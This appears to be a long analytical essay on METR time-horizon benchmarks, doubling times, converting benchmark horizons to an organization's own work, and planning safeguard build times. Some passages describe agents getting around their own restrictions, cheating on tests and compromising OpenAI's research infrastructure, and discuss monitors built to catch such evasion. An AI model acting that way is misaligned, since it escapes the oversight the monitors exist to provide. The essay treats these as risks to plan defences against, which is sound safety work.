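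METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art partly on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but using that judgment as evidence that the trend is continuing would be circular. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report, though it says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

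### Errors in the doubling time

Most of these errors affect the doubling time much less. If every human time in the suite is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon is too, and the whole line on a logarithmic chart moves up by one doubling without changing its slope. An error changes the doubling time only if it is larger for some models than for others, for instance because it grows with task length.

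Even then, an error in the last horizon changes the doubling time less when the trend is long. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is about 13 doublings. If the last horizon is really half as long as measured, the same period contains 12 doublings, and the doubling time is about 8% longer. Over a short trend from one hour to 16 hours, or four doublings, correcting the same error makes the doubling time 33% longer. The recent doubling time, which planners care about most, is therefore less certain than the long-run one.

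ErnestScribbler tested this in November 2026 by reanalyzing METR's data. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, even if it comes from one or two attempts or from an estimate. The reanalysis carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and the doubling times. The intervals around the horizons widened by 14%, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

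It could not test for one possible bias, that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, those tasks have shorter human times than they would have had with the people who did the easy ones. That would compress the top of the scale, and horizons would have been growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this. Kwa passes on a related warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that because most of the longer tasks have no measured times, a consistent error in estimating them could have led METR to misjudge how much growth accelerated in 2025.

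METR's January 2026 update shows how much the recent doubling time can depend on the task suite. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, while the models stayed the same.

| Estimate | 170-task suite | 228-task suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
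| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | −21% |

On the larger suite, the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, so the line between them became steeper. For example, OpenAI released the first GPT-4 in March 2023, 986 days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon grew by a factor of 54 between these two models on the smaller suite, which is 5.7 doublings of 172 days each. On the larger suite, it grew by a factor of 91, or 6.5 doublings of 151 days. METR's own figures use all the best models since 2023, but they changed for the same reason. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept the old estimates for its earliest models.

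METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It points out that the new doubling time since 2023 lies within the old interval, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the old interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks. METR also changed the software that runs the tests. On identical tasks, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 minutes to 164 and lowered o3's from 94 to 78, although METR attributes only a small share of the overall changes to the new software.

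Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, from the November 2026 update. That is between the January suite's estimates of 89 days since 2024 and 131 days since 2023, and almost the same as the original suite's 109 days since 2024. A range of three to four and a half months fits the evidence on the recent trend better than any single figure.

### Whether longer tasks are steadily harder for AI

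METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested that assumption in October 2026 on the 228-task suite and 26 models. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta\, f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of model $j$, and $\beta$ is a slope that all models share. The function $f$, also the same for every model, converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can rise quickly or slowly, but it cannot fall. If $f$ is a straight line, this is METR's formula with a common slope.

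Their fuller version uses ideas from item-response theory, a statistical approach behind many school exams that estimates a question's difficulty from who answers it correctly. Each task has its own difficulty, which human time predicts only on average. The method also accounts for the tendency of a model's repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. If attempts were independent, about 60% of sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but in METR's data 83% are.

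To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out about a fifth of the task families, fitted the formulas to the rest, and predicted the missing results. Both of their versions scored better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. The methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the reanalysis gives little reason to revise the latest horizons.

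The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its length but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are, on average, not much harder for AI than tasks that take two. Extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The newsletter Understanding AI described GPT-5, with a horizon of about three hours, as able to complete tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2's two-second ones. That is the correct ratio of human completion times, but difficulty for AI does not grow in proportion to human time.

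The flat stretch also makes the recent doubling time less certain. The early versions of GPT-4 fall within it and are among the first points in the trend since 2023. Small differences in ability there can produce large differences in the horizon, and some of the new estimates for models of that period are outside METR's 95% intervals.

For planning, the bigger concern is tasks longer than 30 hours, which the analyzed suite does not include. Difficulty may not keep rising steadily with length beyond that point. If it hardly rises between one-week and one-month tasks, a small gain in ability would take the best agents from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon, and an organization with a one-month threshold would have much less warning than the trend suggests. If difficulty rises unusually fast over that range, horizons could stall while agents keep improving. Checks that assume a straight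 line would not detect either case.

Nguyen and Fithian found that their estimates of ability, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost exactly. The regular growth on the chart may therefore be growth in ability, which human time happens to track well because the conversion between the two is nearly linear over most of the range. They suggest also plotting models' success rates at fixed task lengths, such as one, four and 16 hours, against release date. An organization that does this for tasks at its threshold length would see success rates rise before the 50% horizon reaches that length.

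### Whether growth will slow down

No exponential growth in the real world continues forever, so the practical question is whether this one will slow before agents reach a given threshold. METR compared several shapes in its original analysis and found that an exponential fit the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that shoots up to infinity at a fixed date. It also rejects an S-shaped logistic curve, because it has seen no slowdown and because small differences in early data can produce wildly different ceilings. The formula for such a curve shows why:

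$$H(d) = \frac{L}{1+e^{-k(d-d_0)}} \approx L\,e^{-k d_0}\,e^{k d} \quad \text{well before } d_0$$

$H$ is the horizon at date $d$, $L$ is the ceiling, $k$ is the growth rate, and $d_0$ is the inflection point, after which growth slows. Early data determine $k$ and the product $L\,e^{-k d_0}$, but not $L$ and $d_0$ separately. If the inflection point comes one doubling time later, a ceiling twice as high fits the early data equally well. A ceiling of one month and a ceiling of ten years can therefore look the same until growth begins to slow.

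*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) argues that the slowdown is already visible. It separates models' base capabilities from the reasoning capabilities that arrived with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, and gives each its own curve. Of the three shapes it compares, the S-curve had by far the smallest error. By its account, growth in base capabilities began to slow just after o1-preview came out, and reasoning has produced most of the progress since. The paper expected reasoning to pass its own inflection point soon and capabilities to level off in the near future.

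A better fit to past data is weak evidence for that forecast. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the results from METR's January suite, including one that levels off. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly. Moss also states in the title that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude, a much larger error than Barry found.

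Some forecasters expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027. Horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024, then about tenfold a year as companies expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Reinforcement learning used only a small share of computing power at first, so companies could expand it very quickly. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as their total computing power.

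The November 2026 update is the best test so far of both arguments, and it gives little support to either. Faisal reports that the exponential trend has not broken. A tenfold increase per year is 3.3 doublings, or one every 3.6 months, which matches the doubling time in the update. A working week is nearly three doublings above the 320 minutes of Claude Opus 4.5, the longest horizon in METR's January release. That comparison is rough because it spans two suites, but it is hard to reconcile with a plateau soon after February 2026. A plateau could still come later, and the forecast about reinforcement learning extends another year.

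A smaller slowdown could have gone unnoticed. METR changed its tasks in the same update, and its previous change of tasks had shifted the measured recent doubling time by about a fifth. Another shift of that size could hide a rise in the doubling time from 3.6 months to a little over four. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the update's title that the capabilities it covers "are getting harder to measure".

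A METR assessment of Anthropic published on November 5 also provides evidence against diminishing returns. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the assessment found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. The assessment estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to three times), and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. If so, AI research assistance may offset a slowdown in reinforcement learning. However, the assessment covers only Anthropic, and Newsroom America describes the published version as heavily redacted.

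The case for a slowdown is stronger for work that a program cannot score. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on checkable tasks could therefore continue without slowing while progress on other work lags, and the horizon chart would not show the lag.

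Other researchers think the standard trend understates progress. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* notes that people also fail more often as tasks get longer, so it measures the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. It finds that this horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

Part of that difference comes from how the new measure is defined, as the point where the model's falling curve crosses the human one. If the human curve falls 70% as steeply as the model's, an improvement that raises the model's curve moves the crossing point more than three times as far as it moves the 50% horizon. The result also depends on why people failed, and METR does not regard its testers' failures as a good guide to difficulty. The 1.9-month figure is therefore a poor basis for a threshold defined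 by a fixed success rate, but it does suggest that agents could overtake people on long tasks sooner than the 50% trend implies.

Kwa takes seriously an argument that task horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially. An AI system that could do everything people can would have no limit on the length of its tasks, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so growth would have to speed up before then. Almost nothing is known about how soon or how sharply this would happen. Kwa notes that in one prominent forecasting model, changing the single number that controls this effect moves the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

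The measurements up to November 2026 support continued exponential growth for the next few doublings better than they support an imminent plateau. They do not show how long the growth will last, and the uncertainty increases with every doubling between today's horizon and the threshold.

### Checklist for a newly published horizon

1. Find the name of the suite and the length of its longest tasks. Compare the new horizon only with others from the same suite. On the January 2026 suite, treat anything above 16 hours as a sign of a very capable model and not as a measurement.
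2. Convert the interval into doublings before looking at the estimate. The 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 span about 3.6 doublings, and any date calculated from that horizon is uncertain by at least that much.
3. Count the tasks near the horizon that have measured human times. If most have estimates, allow for more error than the published interval shows.
4. Look for how the tester scored cheating and whether it gives the horizon under other rules. If the answers differ by more than a factor of two, use the whole range.
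5. If the threshold requires 80% success, check whether the 80% horizon comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. If it does, repeat the calculation with an 80% horizon twice as long.
6. Ignore small differences between models. Errors partly cancel when models attempt the same tasks, but Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.
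7. For a new doubling time, check which release dates it covers and whether the tester ran the older models on the new tasks. Do not change the doubling time in a plan because of a single model.
8. Check whether the developer had to approve the report, and read the tester's own page if the figure comes from a news story.

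## Converting benchmark horizons to an organization's own work

An agent that completes half of METR's eight-hour tasks will usually manage only much shorter jobs in a company's own work. The conversion factor is the agent's horizon on METR's tasks divided by its horizon on the company's work. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 20 hours on METR's suite and two hours on the company's own jobs, the factor is ten. In AI research, the best-documented case, the factor was probably between ten and 35 in autumn 2026, depending on the success rate and on how one treats tasks that nobody could have done.

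### Why agents do worse at work

Part of the gap comes from whose time is measured, because METR times people who are new to a project. Suppose a bug takes a newcomer two hours to fix, most of it spent reading unfamiliar code, and takes the person who maintains that code 20 minutes. If an agent fixes half of such bugs, its 50% horizon is two hours in the newcomer's time and 20 minutes in the maintainer's, a conversion factor of six for the same agent.

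The agent also does worse when it lacks what the maintainer knows. METR writes its task instructions to contain everything needed, but most real work draws on earlier conversations, familiarity with the code and unwritten knowledge. Goals are often unclear too. Someone who asks an agent to clean up a customer database may not have decided which duplicates matter, and a colleague would ask. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on the messier tasks even within METR's original suite.

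METR also found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. A program checks only what its tests cover, while a reviewer also wants code that colleagues can read and that doesn't break something the tests ignore. An organization that relies on automatic tests to check its agents' work can therefore overestimate the agents, as a benchmark does.

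### METR's judgment tasks

Models did poorly on the two judgment tasks in Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update, which were designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. METR had already used a dataset of rated arguments, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, in testing Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September (METR, 2026).

However, models are getting better at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, and that models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR's own staff had no use for any of the designs, so the bar is presumably lower than being useful to them.

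These results are not measured in hours, so nobody can calculate a conversion factor from them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. An organization that delegates such work cannot get a date for it from the horizon chart, whatever conversion factor it applies.

### What OpenAI found in its own research

Most delegated work lies somewhere between writing a program to a specification and choosing a research direction. The most detailed data on this work come from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI's study of its own researchers, published on November 18, 2026.

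OpenAI had described its method in a September post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent-based AI classifier reviews staff sessions with coding agents and judges whether each task succeeded. OpenAI sorts the tasks by how long it estimates a person would have taken. It leaves out sessions with uncertain outcomes, and its graph omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" covers everyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

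EconoTimes reports the November results for tasks that agents completed without human help. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates from those results, made by placing each group of tasks at the geometric midpoint of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's logistic curve through the two points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours completed unaided | 23% | 46% |
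| Tasks of four to eight hours completed unaided | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6-month doubling on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon barely changed. Success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. On a flatter curve, the 80% horizon falls much further below the 50% horizon.

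The 50% figures are more reliable than the 80% figures, which come from extending the curve far below two hours. If OpenAI's October result for the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 50% horizon would be almost the same, at 2 hours 21 minutes, but the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16.

OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 50% horizon of about two hours because the system works under human direction. In the six months before the announcement, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An organization that wants to know when agents can work unsupervised should count tasks with interventions as failures.

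The kind of work matters at least as much as its length, so a single conversion factor for a whole company would hide large differences between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The odds of success differ by a factor of 11. If the two kinds of task are about equally long, the kind of work changes the odds as much as a nearly 40-fold increase in task length does on the October curve.

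### How delegation distorts the figures

Staff change what they delegate as agents improve. OpenAI found that its researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks during 2026. Grouping tasks by how long they take a human corrects for the extra length, but a three-hour task from October may still be harder in other ways than one from March. If so, the rise from 23% to 46% understates how much the agents improved. The rise can also overstate the improvement if people learn which requests are hopeless and stop making them.

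People probably also lower the success rate by giving agents tasks that are unlikely to succeed. By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of agent computing a day at the company's public prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. Someone who already has several agents running needs little attention to give another one a task that will probably fail, and METR's suite has no equivalent of these attempts.

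An organization can avoid the problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the model, as METR did in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used a single task and measured people working with an agent rather than an agent alone, but the design would also work for unaided agents.

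### Naam's case against the benchmark horizons

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do. He used OpenAI's figures and similar ones that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The benchmark horizons he expected for the companies' models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

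Naam also compared the internal horizons with that of the best model available anywhere on September 1. He put that model's 80% benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes from the rough calculation above. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for that model, is consistent with these short horizons. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and says that humans remain involved, although some components are becoming automated.

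Naam notes the objections that the ECI might not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the delegated tasks were impossible.

The ECI matters because Naam converted models' ECI scores into his benchmark horizons. His 80% horizon of 26.7 hours looks too high. With a curve as steep as GPT-5's, it would mean a 50% horizon of about 146 hours, or nearly four working weeks. News reports of METR's November update put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about one working week. On the same curve, that corresponds to an 80% horizon of about seven hours, which is 36 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. This objection counts heavily against the ratios of 133 and 177 but leaves those of 33 and 41 roughly unchanged.

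Impossible tasks could explain a good part of what remains. People have completed most of the tasks in METR's suite, but staff may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist or to get a result that the data cannot give. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Repeating the October calculation for only the possible tasks raises the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 34, which would cut Naam's factor of 33 to about 16. Even if 30% of tasks were impossible, a factor of about seven would remain.

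Nobody outside Anthropic can settle whether its agents do much better. Naam says Anthropic has not released data of the same detail and quality, which he calls irresponsible. The one outside review is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. OpenAI and Google arrived at similar figures, which suggests that the gap is not specific to one company but is weak evidence about Anthropic.

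Another reason for caution is that Nguyen and Fithian found little increase in difficulty for AI as tasks lengthen from two to 30 minutes. Both companies' 80% horizons fall within that range. If the same is true of company work, a small improvement in an agent could move its 80% horizon from nine minutes to 30 and cut the conversion factor by two thirds.

Naam's claim that the gap is widening is less well supported than his claim that it is large. He points out that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. On the rough figures above, the gap at 80% success roughly tripled between March and October, but the gap at 50%, where the evidence is better, grew by only about half. Harder delegated tasks could account for some of that growth.

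The gap is still a factor of at least ten at 50% success and probably more at 80%. At 50%, a benchmark horizon of 40 hours is 18 times OpenAI's horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes, or 11 times if 15% of the delegated tasks were impossible. This assumes that OpenAI's staff were mostly using agents about as capable as GPT-6 Astra. If many used weaker agents, the true factor is smaller.

### How to measure a local horizon

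A hospital or a bank can measure its own horizon from the tasks its people already give to agents. It should not use OpenAI's factor, because its work, records and staff differ from OpenAI's.

1. **Sample the delegated tasks.** Draw them at random from the quarter's logs, with similar numbers in each doubling of length from about 15 minutes to 16 hours. Include the ones people abandoned. Keep different kinds of work apart if their success rates differ as much as OpenAI's did.
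2. **Estimate the human time before the run.** Whoever delegates the task writes down how long a colleague who knows the project would need. An estimate made afterwards tends to shrink when the agent found the task easy. Have staff do a few of the tasks without AI to see how far off the estimates are.
3. **Score by acceptance without rework.** A task succeeds if somebody used the result as delivered, with no help along the way and no repairs afterwards. Ask the reviewer to mark tasks that nobody could have done, and calculate the horizon with and without them.
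4. **Keep the unclear cases.** Suppose 37 tasks out of 100 succeed, 43 fail and 20 are unclear. Leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.
5. **Fit METR's curve and check it against the raw rates.** Compare the curve with the actual success rate in each range of lengths, especially below 30 minutes. If agents fail one in ten of even the shortest tasks, the curve will give a misleading 80% horizon.
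6. **Divide.** Take the benchmark horizon of the same agent at the same success rate and divide it by the local horizon.
7. **Repeat every quarter.** Besides the new sample, rerun a fixed set of old tasks with the current agent, and keep the old solutions where the agent can't find them. If results improve on the fixed set but not on the new sample, staff are probably delegating harder work.

The estimates of human time will be the weakest part of the conversion. If ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data is a guide, an organization whose staff all estimate too optimistically will get the wrong horizon but about the right growth rate, provided that they stay equally optimistic. Using the same estimation instructions each quarter should help with that.

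The sample doesn't have to be enormous. With 100 independent tasks spread evenly around the horizon, and a curve about as steep as those above, the 95% interval is roughly a factor of 1.8 either way for the 50% horizon and more than a factor of three for the 80% horizon. With 400 tasks, these factors fall to about 1.4 and 1.8. Tasks from the same project tend to succeed or fail together, so a real sample gives less information than its size suggests.

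Growth takes longer to detect. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 0.8 doublings a quarter, but two samples of 100 tasks can easily differ by 1.2 doublings by chance. An organization would need two or three quarters of data to tell whether its own horizon was keeping up with the published trend.

### When the harm is itself a clean task

A conversion factor describes how well agents do the organization's own work, but some harms are much more like METR's tasks than like that work. Breaking into a computer system is the clearest example. The goal is definite, the attacker learns at once whether an attempt has worked, and the code doesn't have to be readable. An attacker with many possible targets can also choose ones that require no inside knowledge.

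Dividing the horizon by 33 in such a case would make the threshold look five doublings further away than it is. A horizon measured on attacks, such as AISI's cyber horizon, is the right one to use, without a workplace factor. The same applies to agents that get around their own restrictions or cheat on a test, because they can see from the environment whether they have succeeded.

An organization that judges danger by how often its agents complete the tasks staff give them may think it has more time than it does. OpenAI had an example of this during the months its study covers. On July 20, it temporarily shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. These were not necessarily the agents its researchers used for everyday coding. But in October, after several more months of progress, agents at the company still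 failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that staff gave them.

The local horizon is the better guide for the review of unattended work, because people stop checking when agents do well at the jobs they are actually given. The conversion factor should again come from the kind of work being left unattended. A company that leaves agents alone to watch its training runs should use their success rate at that task. An average that includes their failures at inference code would suggest that staff are still checking everything, when they may have stopped checking the monitoring months ago.

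## Calculating the date and when to start building

Once an organization has a threshold and a horizon for the same kind of work, its lead time takes one line of arithmetic. If today's horizon is $H$ and it doubles every $D$ months, then after $t$ months it is $H \times 2^{t/D}$. Setting this equal to the threshold $T$ and solving for $t$ gives the lead time $L$:

$$L = D \log_2\frac{T}{H}$$

The logarithm is the number of doublings left. $T$ and $H$ have to refer to the same success rate.

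Suppose a company needs nine months to build a monitoring system that catches agents getting around their restrictions, and wants it in place before the best agents' 50% horizon reaches 160 hours, about a working month. The benchmark horizon applies to this harm without a workplace conversion. Faisal reports that the best current models can finish tasks of about a working week, so $H$ is roughly 40 hours and the threshold is two doublings away. The table counts from early December 2026 and uses both the recent doubling time and METR's figure for the period since 2019.

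| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 196 days (6.4 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 7.2 months | 12.9 months |
| Agents reach 160 hours | Mid-July 2027 | Early January 2028 |
| Slack if the nine-month build starts now | 1.8 months late | 3.9 months to spare |
| Last date to start building | Mid-October 2026 | Early April 2027 |
| Horizon on that date | 28 hours | 61 hours |

The last row comes from working backward. A build time of $B$ months uses up $B/D$ doublings, so the company has to start when the horizon reaches

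$$S = T \times 2^{-B/D}$$

On the faster trend this is 28 hours, which the best agents have already passed.

The recent doubling time is the better guide for projecting two doublings ahead, because the 196-day average includes years of slower progress. But the faster rate may not apply to every kind of work. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and companies can train models on the result.

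### How errors move the date

If the current horizon is wrong by a factor $f$, the lead time is wrong by $D \log_2 f$, however far away the threshold is. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for an error shared by all the human times equals 1.2 doublings, or 4.3 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The company's lead time could then be between 2.9 and 11.5 months, and its monitoring system could be anywhere from six months late to two and a half months early.

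This error can cancel out. If the company chose 160 hours because METR's tasks of that length look dangerous, the threshold and the horizon are wrong by the same factor, so their ratio is still right. But if it chose 160 hours because its own engineers would need a month for such a job, the full error applies. Defining a threshold by example tasks in the suite is therefore safer than picking a round number of hours.

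An error in the doubling time moves the date more when the threshold is further away. The evidence on the recent trend fits a doubling time between three and four and a half months, which gives a lead time of six to nine months for two doublings and 21 to 31 months for seven. At 3.6 months per doubling, the threshold has to be nearly six doublings away before an error of 0.75 months in the doubling time moves the date as much as a 2.3-fold error in the horizon. The choice between the recent trend and the 196-day trend moves the date that much after only one and a half doublings, because the two trends differ by 2.8 months per doubling.

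For harms that depend on how well agents do the organization's own work, the conversion factor can move the date more than either. Naam's factor of 33 for OpenAI at 80% success equals five doublings, which adds 18 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months if the factor stays constant. At 50% success, the factors of 11 to 18 from OpenAI's October figures add 12 to 15 months.

The conversion factor may well change over time. OpenAI's internal 50% horizon was about 2 hours 13 minutes in October and had been doubling roughly every five months. Reaching 160 hours from there takes 6.2 doublings, which is 22 months if the internal horizon doubles as fast as the benchmark horizon and 31 months if it keeps doubling every five months. An organization that has measured its own horizon for several quarters can avoid this problem by putting its own horizon and doubling time into the formula, without a conversion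 factor.

If the company in the example wrongly divided its 40 hours by 33, it would expect to need its monitoring system in January 2029 instead of July 2027.

### If the doubling time keeps shrinking

The formula assumes that $D$ is constant, but it has fallen over the years. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. The latest figure, 3.6 months, is about 110 days. These figures suggest that each recent doubling took roughly 5% to 10% less time than the one before. But the evidence for 2026 is mixed, because METR had already estimated 89 days for models released since 2024 using its January suite, and the latest figure is higher than that.

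The better reason to expect a shorter doubling time is that AI now speeds up AI research. METR estimated in its assessment of Anthropic that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before, and Cotra worked out how much help researchers must be getting for that to be true. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power is growing at the same rate as before, and algorithms supplied between half and two thirds of the earlier progress, algorithms have to improve about two and a half to three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Better algorithms need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work increases, it has to increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress.

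To allow for some uncertainty, Cotra takes the speed-up as two to three times, which gives a four- to nine-fold increase in research labor. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough final figure is tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelvefold. Cotra argues that the effect could compound, since better models would speed up the researchers who build the next ones.

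Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer but is less sure that progress will keep accelerating afterward. Davidson thinks the twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold research back. But the shortage could still slow research later, and some algorithms may show their value only in larger training runs, which more research labor cannot supply.

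A planner can test how much this disagreement matters. If the doubling time itself halves every $h$ months, the lead time for $n$ doublings is

$$L = h \log_2\left(1 + \frac{n D \ln 2}{h}\right)$$

The table compares a halving every 12 months with a milder assumption, that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

| Doubling time | Two doublings | Five doublings | Seven doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
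| Stays at 196 days | 12.9 months | 32 months | 45 months |
| Stays at 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 18 months | 25 months |
| Starts at 3.6 months, each doubling 10% shorter | 6.8 months | 15 months | 19 months |
| Starts at 3.6 months, halves every year | 6.0 months | 12 months | 16 months |

Even in the fastest row, the 160-hour threshold arrives little more than a month earlier, so the company can act before settling the argument about compounding. Under the same assumption, a threshold seven doublings away arrives more than nine months earlier. Someone planning that far ahead should treat the constant-rate date as a late estimate and recalculate whenever a new doubling time appears.

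### Delays before and after a measurement

The formula counts from the date the best agents reached the horizon $H$. That is usually the measured model's release date, which comes some time before METR publishes its result. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, came out on November 24, 2025, and METR added it to its page on December 19. For an open-weight model, which anyone can download, METR also has to find a provider that runs the model correctly and keeps none of the data, because most of the test tasks are private. If the model with the 40-hour horizon was two months old in early December, the company should subtract two months from its lead time.

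The next adjustment depends on whose agents could do the harm. A developer's staff have new models before release, while a customer gets them on release at the earliest, and later if its security team has to approve them. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. The table applies illustrative delays to the example's 7.2 months.

| Whose agents | Adjustment | Lead time left |
|---|---|---|
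| A developer's internal models, in use two months before release | −2 −2 | 3.2 months |
| The newest public models | −2 | 5.2 months |
| The models a company approves three months after release | −2 +3 | 8.2 months |
| Open-weight models, if they are six months behind | −2 +6 | 11.2 months |

Only the last row leaves enough time for a nine-month build. Open-weight models have a longer lead time, but some safeguards are needed sooner. A developer can filter requests only to models it runs itself, so it needs the filter by the earlier date. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without the filter, so potential targets need defenses that work without the developer's help, such as a better-protected network, no later than the open-weight date.

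### How long safeguards take to build

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, argues in its *Issue Brief* on thresholds that they should be set early, partly because severe risks can take a lot of time and money to address. Few organizations have published how long their safeguards took.

The best-documented case is Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, which combine filters against misuse with security against the theft of model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the decision to activate them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was far enough below the threshold for biological and other such weapons that it did not need the protections. But it had improved on some of the relevant tests, and Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold. After the launch, the company decided to protect its next most advanced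 model whether or not that model needed it. It activated the protections with Claude Opus 4 in May.

That makes about three months from decision to activation, but that greatly understates the build time, because much of the work was already under way. In a July 2023 post, Anthropic had discussed one of the main controls, which requires a second person to approve any access to the weights. It had invited outsiders to attack its filters in 2024, and outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the security controls. Counting from the 2023 post, the build took 22 months. The full program had more than 100 new security controls, and 5.2% of employees worked in security or closely related jobs.

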